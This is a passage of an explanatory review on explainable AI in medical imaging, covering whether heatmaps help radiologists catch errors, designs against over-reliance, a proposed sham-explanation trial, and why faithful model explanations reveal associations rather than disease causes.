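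Differences in labelling and X-ray view may also have contributed. A program had extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so some of the supposed false alarms there were probably real findings that the labels had missed. In Hanoi, five radiologists had agreed on each label. The Hanoi films were also all taken with the X-ray beam entering from behind, while in nearly two in five NIH test films it entered from the front.

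There is also a mathematical reason not to expect much from heatmaps of this kind. In the convolutional network, the full map $M_c$ behind the Grad-CAM picture for finding $c$, added up over its $n$ grid squares, equals the network's score $z_c$ minus a constant, multiplied by the number of squares:

$$\sum_{u} M_c(u)=n\,(z_c-b_c).$$

The map therefore shows the same evidence that produced the score, adding only where it lies in the image. A confident false alarm is also based on strong evidence inside the chest, so the location may not reveal the error.

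Hospitals can filter out false alarms better with the network's confidence than with its heatmaps. Keeping only the highest-confidence half of the convolutional network's reported findings reduced false alarms in Hanoi from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps reduced them to only 50.3%, and at NIH it made them slightly more common. When the researchers recalibrated the detector with labelled films from each new hospital, the heatmap still did not help identify false alarms, but it helped somewhat with missed findings, raising the AUC by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four pairings of a network with an outside site. The researchers think a hospital would do better to use its labelled films to readjust the reporting thresholds. With the thresholds from NIH, the convolutional network detected less than 1% of the cases of fluid in the lung tissue at Stanford.

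Chapagai and colleagues did not test any readers, so these results do not rule out that the maps could help a radiologist. The measure $E$ only records whether the attribution falls on the chest. A map that highlights the wrong lung therefore scores as well as one that highlights the lesion, though a radiologist would see the difference.

### Designs meant to reduce over-reliance

Sánchez suggests that AI advice helps most when checking it takes less work than making the diagnosis from scratch. A mark on a mammogram meets this condition because the radiologist can look at the marked spot, but a fluent paragraph arguing for a rare disease often doesn't. This is still a hypothesis, but several designs follow it by giving the clinician something to compare or check instead of a verdict.

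The two positive safety results in Ud Din and colleagues' review both come from such designs, by Cabitza and colleagues. In one, the system presents the case for and against a diagnosis, and the clinician decides between them. With ten clinicians, this improved accuracy and made trust match the system's reliability better than a single prediction did. The other adds deliberate effort, or "friction", by showing similar past cases instead of a heatmap that justifies an answer. With 16 readers, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%.

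Both studies are small, and the same research group ran them, so other groups need to repeat them. The review also cites an experiment on counterfactual images as the strongest evidence for explanations based on examples. Its 118 participants understood, trusted and liked these images more than heatmaps, but none had medical expertise, so their responses are weak evidence about whether a radiologist would catch more errors.

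Showing clinicians alternative diagnoses is not enough to help them catch the system's errors. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists followed a wrong first choice on a ranked list of five diagnoses far more often than they followed a wrong short answer. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete, so people stop thinking of diagnoses that are not on it. The court-like design instead gives the clinician a reason to doubt each option.

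A simpler form of friction is a required pause, or a rule that the radiologist must record her own reading before the AI's answer appears. The melanoma study offers some indirect support for the rule, because dermatologists seemed to look harder when they disagreed with the explained diagnosis. Their eyes settled on an average of 22.7 points in an image when they disagreed and 16.7 when they agreed. Recording a first reading would make every disagreement with the AI visible, which might prompt radiologists to look harder too.

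But the same rule could weaken good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but had little effect afterwards. A pause also takes time whether or not the AI is wrong, and thirty seconds on each of 60 films adds half an hour to the day. Like a heatmap, any such rule therefore needs to be tested by weighing the errors it prevents against the correct advice it causes clinicians to reject.

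### A trial with a sham explanation

A convincing trial would give every radiologist the same AI answers and confidence scores and randomly vary what else appears on the screen:

- nothing more;
- the real explanation;
- a sham explanation, such as a heatmap taken from another patient's film;
- the case for and against the answer, shown after the radiologist has recorded her own reading.

The sham would separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of simply having one. If radiologists did equally well with real and sham heatmaps, they would not be using the information in the real ones. In a similar small test, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the reasons attached to an AI's recommended insulin dose in ten cases without telling the doctors. A trial of this kind should use films from past patients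 whose diagnoses are already known, so that no sham can affect anyone's care.

The trial should use errors the AI really made, including missed findings, and some should come from a hospital outside its training data. Errors should also be about as common as in practice, because radiologists who see one in every third case will soon become more suspicious than usual. Keeping errors this rare requires a large trial. If radiologists correct 50% of the AI's errors without an explanation, researchers need about 390 errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% with one. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, that means 7,800 readings per group, and more in practice because readings by the same radiologist tend to be similar.

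An explanation that passed could then be tested in a trial with current patients, without the sham. Such a trial is feasible in screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard mammogram reading and counted the cancers that appeared between screening rounds. A similar trial could use the AI in both groups and the explanation in only one.

Such a trial should run for at least a year and include some readings without AI at the beginning and end, to check whether radiologists are slowly losing the ability to read a film alone. Explanations that helped them catch the AI's errors would not be worth that loss. In four Polish endoscopy centres, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before AI became routine there and 22.4% afterwards, though other changes over those months may explain the fall.

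## When does explaining a model show what causes a disease?

A radiologist and a researcher might both want to know the cause of a diagnosis but mean different things by it. The radiologist, checking one film, needs to know what the model responded to, while the researcher, looking for a treatment, needs to know what would make patients better.

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, uses a definition from the philosophy of science that X causes Y if manipulating X changes Y or the probability of its values. By this definition, explanations can reveal causes of the model's output. When DeGrave's team swapped the side markers on two chest X-rays, the network's estimate of COVID-19 changed, so the marker was one cause of that estimate. Editing the X-rays did not change the patients' illness, and finding a cause of the disease would require changing something in the body.

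### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) divides learning tasks in much the same way.

Suppose a network predicts strokes from brain scans, and a faithful explanation shows that the network relies on small bright spots. Suppose also that half of the people scanned have high blood pressure, which causes both the spots and strokes, and that the spots themselves are harmless.

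| Blood pressure | Share with spots | Stroke risk with spots | Stroke risk without spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Normal | 20% | 10% | 10% |

Two observations are associated if knowing one helps a doctor predict the other. Of the people with spots, 80% have high blood pressure, so their average risk is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10%, or 26%. For people without spots, it is 14%. The spots are therefore useful for prediction, and the explanation correctly shows that the network uses them.

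Intervention is about what would happen if somebody removed the spots. With $X$ for spots, $Y$ for a stroke and $B$ for blood pressure, the answer is

$$P(Y\mid do(X=x))=\sum_b P(Y\mid X=x,B=b)\,P(B=b).$$

The "do" means that someone sets $X$ instead of observing it. A drug that cleared the spots would not change anyone's blood pressure, so the sum uses the overall share of people with high blood pressure, 50%, in both cases. The stroke risk is then 20% with or without spots, so the drug would prevent no strokes. Lowering high blood pressure would cut a patient's stroke risk from 30% to 10%.

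A counterfactual question is about one person, such as whether a woman with high blood pressure who had a stroke would have avoided it if her blood pressure had been normal. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people like her, 300 have strokes, but only 100 would with normal blood pressure. If high blood pressure never protects anyone from a stroke, those 100 are among the 300, so the chance that she would have avoided hers is 200 in 300, or 67%. Without that assumption, some or all of the 100 could be people outside the 300, and the chance could be anywhere from 67% to 100%. Even a perfect trial would not narrow this range, because nobody can observe the same woman with both high and normal blood pressure.

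The asthma rule in the pneumonia records was also a true association that would have been dangerous as a guide to treatment.

### A large weight on scanner noise

The spots at least predict strokes, but a faithful explanation can also highlight something with no connection to the disease, like the watermark pixel that Clark's team described. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call such an input a suppressor variable, because the model uses it only to remove noise from another input. In a version of their example with the signs changed, scanner noise $n$ replaces the watermark. One measurement mixes the noise with the disease signal $z$, so $x_1=z+n$, and another records only the noise, so $x_2=n$. The best prediction is again $x_1-x_2=z$. If $z=1$ and $n=3$, the inputs are 4 and 3, and the prediction is 1, equal to $z$.

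The gradient gives the two inputs weights of 1 and −1. Their Shapley values, measured from an average of zero, are 4 and −3. Both methods describe the calculation correctly, but a researcher who read their results as facts about the disease would wrongly conclude that scanner noise protects against it.

Even the question "does $x_2$ affect the output?" has different answers for two changes to $x_2$, neither of which affects the patient. If a developer sets $x_2$ to 0 and leaves $x_1$ alone, the prediction rises from 1 to 4. If the scanner becomes noisier and $n$ rises from 3 to 5, the inputs become 6 and 5 and the prediction stays at 1.

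The noise in the two inputs doesn't have to be identical. If it has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, and only $x_1$ contains the disease signal, the best linear model's weights have the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

Haufe and colleagues use variances of 0.8 and 0.5 in an illustration. With those variances and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is about −1.01, so the useless input gets slightly more weight than the informative one.

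One medical example is a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a reading that is ordinary at 75 may be a warning sign at 25, and a good model adjusts for this. An explanation of the model would then show old age lowering the predicted risk, although age is unrelated to the disease.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) credits Haufe and others with showing the problem for linear models in 2014. It proves that most of the popular methods it studies give a suppressor some importance, and these include LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), had found the same weakness by experiment. Using a readable model does not avoid the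 problem, since the example is itself a two-term linear model.

Haufe and colleagues propose, as a minimum requirement, that a method should give a feature importance only if the feature is statistically associated with the disease. One method that can meet this requirement, called Pattern, relates the model's output to each input separately. In the example, the output varies with $x_1$ but is unrelated to $x_2$, so $x_2$ gets no importance. A developer deciding which inputs to keep would find Pattern misleading, because the model still needs $x_2$. A researcher would find it more useful than the weights but still could not infer causes from it, because a hospital tag, for example, is associated with pneumonia and so meets the requirement without causing the disease.

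### Which way the arrows point

A causal diagram makes such assumptions visible. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. In the stroke example, arrows run from blood pressure to both spots and strokes. Blood pressure is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things go together even when neither affects the other. The diagram has no arrow from spots to strokes, which is also a strong assumption, because it means that the spots have no direct effect on strokes.

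Castro and colleagues use such diagrams to ask whether the image causes the label or the reverse. They imagine that someone digitally edited the image before it was labelled, and ask whether the label could have been different. If a dermatologist labels a photograph "suspicious" by looking at it, an edit could change the label, so the arrow runs from image to label. Editing the photograph would not change a biopsy result. In that case the arrow runs from disease to image, because the cancer causes the lesion's appearance.

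An explanation can only show what a model has learned, which depends on the labels used to train it. A network trained on dermatologists' labels learns what makes dermatologists suspicious, while one trained on biopsy results learns what cancer does to skin. A heatmap from the second network might reveal a new sign of melanoma, but removing that sign would not cure the disease, just as bleaching a dark mole would leave the cancer in place.

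A scan can still record a cause, such as a narrowed neck artery that may lead to a stroke years later. Castro and colleagues therefore draw the patient's anatomy and the image as separate points in their diagram. The anatomy may cause the stroke, and it also produces the image, which is why the image can predict the stroke.

Selecting patients for a dataset can create associations that don't exist in the wider population. Suppose 10% of patients have an odd-looking mole, 10% have a family history of melanoma, and the two are unrelated. A clinic biopsies anyone with either. Among the biopsied patients, everyone without an odd-looking mole has a family history, compared with 10% of those with one. A model trained on these patients could use a mole's normal appearance to predict a family history, and an accurate explanation would show that it does, even though the two are unrelated outside the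 biopsied group.

Data alone often can't show which of two related things causes the other. A statistician given only scans and referral decisions would find it hard to tell whether scans cause referrals or referrals cause scans, though anyone who has worked in a hospital knows. *A Review of Causality for Learning Algorithms in Medical Image Analysis* (2022) similarly concludes that images alone don't contain enough information to identify causal links, but that they can help when researchers combine them with medical knowledge.

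### What a counterfactual image assumes

A structural causal model adds an equation to each point in the diagram, giving its value in terms of its direct causes and everything else that affects it. With these equations, a researcher can try to answer what a patient's scan would have looked like if her blood pressure had been normal. Suppose the equation for the number of spots $S$ is

$$S=0.2\,(P-120)+U,$$

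where $P$ is blood pressure and $U$ stands for everything else about the patient. A woman with a pressure of 160 has 11 spots. Her blood pressure accounts for 8 of them, so $U$ is 3. Setting $P$ to 120 and keeping $U$ the same gives 3 spots, and an image generator can redraw her scan with the other 8 erased.

Now suppose that diabetes, which the hospital did not record, raises both blood pressure and the number of spots. Some of the apparent effect of blood pressure is then due to diabetes. If the true coefficient is 0.05, blood pressure accounts for only 2 of her spots, and the correct picture has 9. Both pictures would look equally realistic, so the researcher could not tell from image quality which is right. The researcher has to assume that the arrows are correct, that the equations have the right form and, above all, that no common cause is missing. Haufe and colleagues cite a proof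 that recommending changes to a person's circumstances generally requires perfect knowledge of such a model, which observational data alone cannot supply.

An auditor who alters X-rays to look for shortcuts depends less on this, because she can test the classifier on each altered image, whereas nobody can rerun a patient's illness under different conditions.

### Can an opaque model give understanding?

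*Explainable AI*, the perspective that argued for inspecting models for rare failures, presents an optimistic view of what people could discover by explaining models. If a model has learned abstractions that let it predict well in new situations, people could learn them by explaining the model. Philosophers have debated for several years whether people would then understand the world or only the model.

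Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, thinks that opacity is not the main obstacle. What limits understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it models. Sullivan compares three networks that are about equally opaque:

- **A melanoma classifier** has a strong link, because doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer.
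- **Deep Patient**, which researchers at Mount Sinai trained on about 700,000 patients' records to predict 78 diseases, has a weaker one. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. The researchers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test says little about who is ill. That suggests the model was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests.
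- **A face classifier** that guessed sexual orientation from dating photographs has the weakest. Given five photographs of each man, it could tell a gay man from a straight one 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also responded to grooming and to conventions for profile pictures.

According to Sullivan, models like Deep Patient offer "how-possibly" explanations, which describe possible causes. Only further evidence, such as a clinical trial or a study that follows patients over time, can turn one into a "how-actually" explanation.

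Medical knowledge links the appearance of moles to cancer, but it doesn't show that a particular network uses the same features as doctors, which weakens the melanoma example. The audit of five skin-lesion classifiers found that some responded to the pinkness of the whole photograph. Discovering this required examining the classifiers, so reducing link uncertainty can require looking into the model. In a later paper, Sullivan says that the higher-level features a model relies on matter, rather than its inner details. Explanation methods are still useful for identifying those features.

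Jensen (2026) raises a different objection in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*. A network trained on real patients is already linked to the world by its data, unlike an invented toy model, but researchers don't know the mechanism behind the patterns it has found. Jensen therefore compares these networks to phenomenological models, which describe how things vary together without saying why, as a growth chart does for children's age and height. *Machine learning and theory-ladenness* (2026) makes the same comparison and adds that people mostly build such models without using theory from the field where they are applied.

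*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) directly challenges the inference, often made by researchers, that a faithful explanation of a reliable model must describe the world. A reliability test compares predictions with outcomes, and a faithfulness test compares the explanation with the model. Neither test examines how the body produces the disease, so even perfect results on both would not show that the explanation identifies the cause.

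The stroke example shows this if we add a second population in which the spots do cause strokes, raising the risk from 14% to 26%, and blood pressure plays no part. A network trained only on scans and later strokes would make identical predictions in both populations, and a perfect explanation would highlight the same spots. Yet clearing the spots would prevent many strokes in the second population and none in the first.

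McCormick (2026), in *Position*, states the general rule that data can answer a causal question only if every mechanism that fits the data and the stated assumptions gives the same answer. In the nineteenth century, bad smells did predict disease, and cleaning them up often improved health, so the evidence fitted both the theory that foul air caused epidemics and the theory that germs did. More cases of the same kind could not decide between the theories, which required new evidence that separated the smell from the germ. McCormick worries that language models will make it more common to mistake one possible mechanism for the established cause, because they can turn rival mechanisms into one fluent story.

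The two positions are close, and the practical advice for a hospital or a laboratory is nearly the same. Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) had argued that explaining opaque models can produce scientific knowledge, but only within limits set by empirical validation. Sullivan also asks for outside evidence, and all three accept that explanations can supply hypotheses. Oh and Jin are stricter about what counts as a hypothesis, since they think even a candidate needs some support from theory or a way to test it.

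### Reading associations correctly

An explanation can do more than suggest ideas if researchers ask it a question it can answer. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, separate auditing a model from using it to learn about the world. An auditor may want to know how a model behaves on impossible inputs, such as a 90-year-old with a child's bones. A scientist should ask only about combinations that occur. They propose five steps:

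1. State the scientific question in mathematical terms.
2. Check that an ideal model, together with knowledge of how the inputs are distributed, could answer it.
3. Design a description of the model that gives this answer.
4. Estimate it from the available data.
5. Calculate the uncertainty, both from the imperfect model and from the limited data.

Their worked example concerns Portuguese schoolchildren's grades. A network predicts each child's mathematics grade from many facts, and the researcher wants to know how it relates to the grade in Portuguese, $x_p$. The right description averages the model's predictions over the children who actually have that grade:

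$$g(x_p)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat m(X)\mid X_p=x_p\bigr].$$

The estimate was fairly precise for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 out of 20, but very uncertain outside that range, where there were few children. The error bars that include the model's own error depend on the untestable assumption that the training method would find the ideal model on average.

This description also handles the scanner noise correctly. Among scans with any given value of $x_2$, the average prediction is the average disease signal, so the graph is flat and shows that the noise gives no information about the disease. The partial dependence plot, a common alternative, changes $x_2$ while drawing $x_1$ from all the scans. This combines values that never occur together and produces a downward-sloping line.

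Freiesleben and colleagues state that their method answers questions about association only. For the brain scans, it would give stroke risks of 26% and 14%. Those figures are correct, but they do not show whether to treat the spots.

### From a hypothesis to a cause

Several kinds of evidence can take a hypothesis further, and each removes different rival explanations:

| Evidence | What it helps to rule out | What it leaves open |
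|---|---|---|
| Replication at other hospitals | Chance, or a quirk of one scanner | A common cause present everywhere |
| Adjustment for confounders | Common causes on record | Common causes nobody recorded |
| Genetic evidence | Most differences in habits and later illness | Whether the gene acts by another route |
| Laboratory experiments | Mechanisms that fail when tested | Whether people respond in the same way |
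| A randomised trial | Common causes of treatment and outcome, recorded or not | Which effect of the treatment helped |

Repeating the study at other hospitals would not show that the spots are harmless, because they would predict strokes wherever high blood pressure causes both. Adjusting for blood pressure would show it, because the stroke risk is 30% among people with high blood pressure and 10% among the rest, with or without spots. But adjustment works only if the hospital measured blood pressure and the researchers thought to include it.

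Genetic studies rely on parents passing on their gene variants largely at random. If people who inherit variants that raise blood pressure also have more strokes, their later habits are unlikely to explain the extra strokes. The reasoning fails if the variants also damage blood vessels in some other way.

A randomised trial gives the strongest evidence of cause because chance decides who gets the treatment. Castro and colleagues explain that, in a causal diagram, randomising removes every arrow leading into the treatment, including arrows from causes nobody has thought of. But if a pill lowered blood pressure and also reduced the spots, fewer strokes in the treated group would show that the pill worked, but not that the spots caused strokes. Testing that would require a drug that cleared the spots without changing blood pressure.

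Of the discoveries researchers have drawn from models so far, the antibiotics have the strongest causal evidence, because chemists could add a compound to bacteria and see that it killed them. The DNA fragments in Alzheimer's patients' blood might provide a useful test even if they are only debris from dying cells, but in that case changing their length would not treat the disease.
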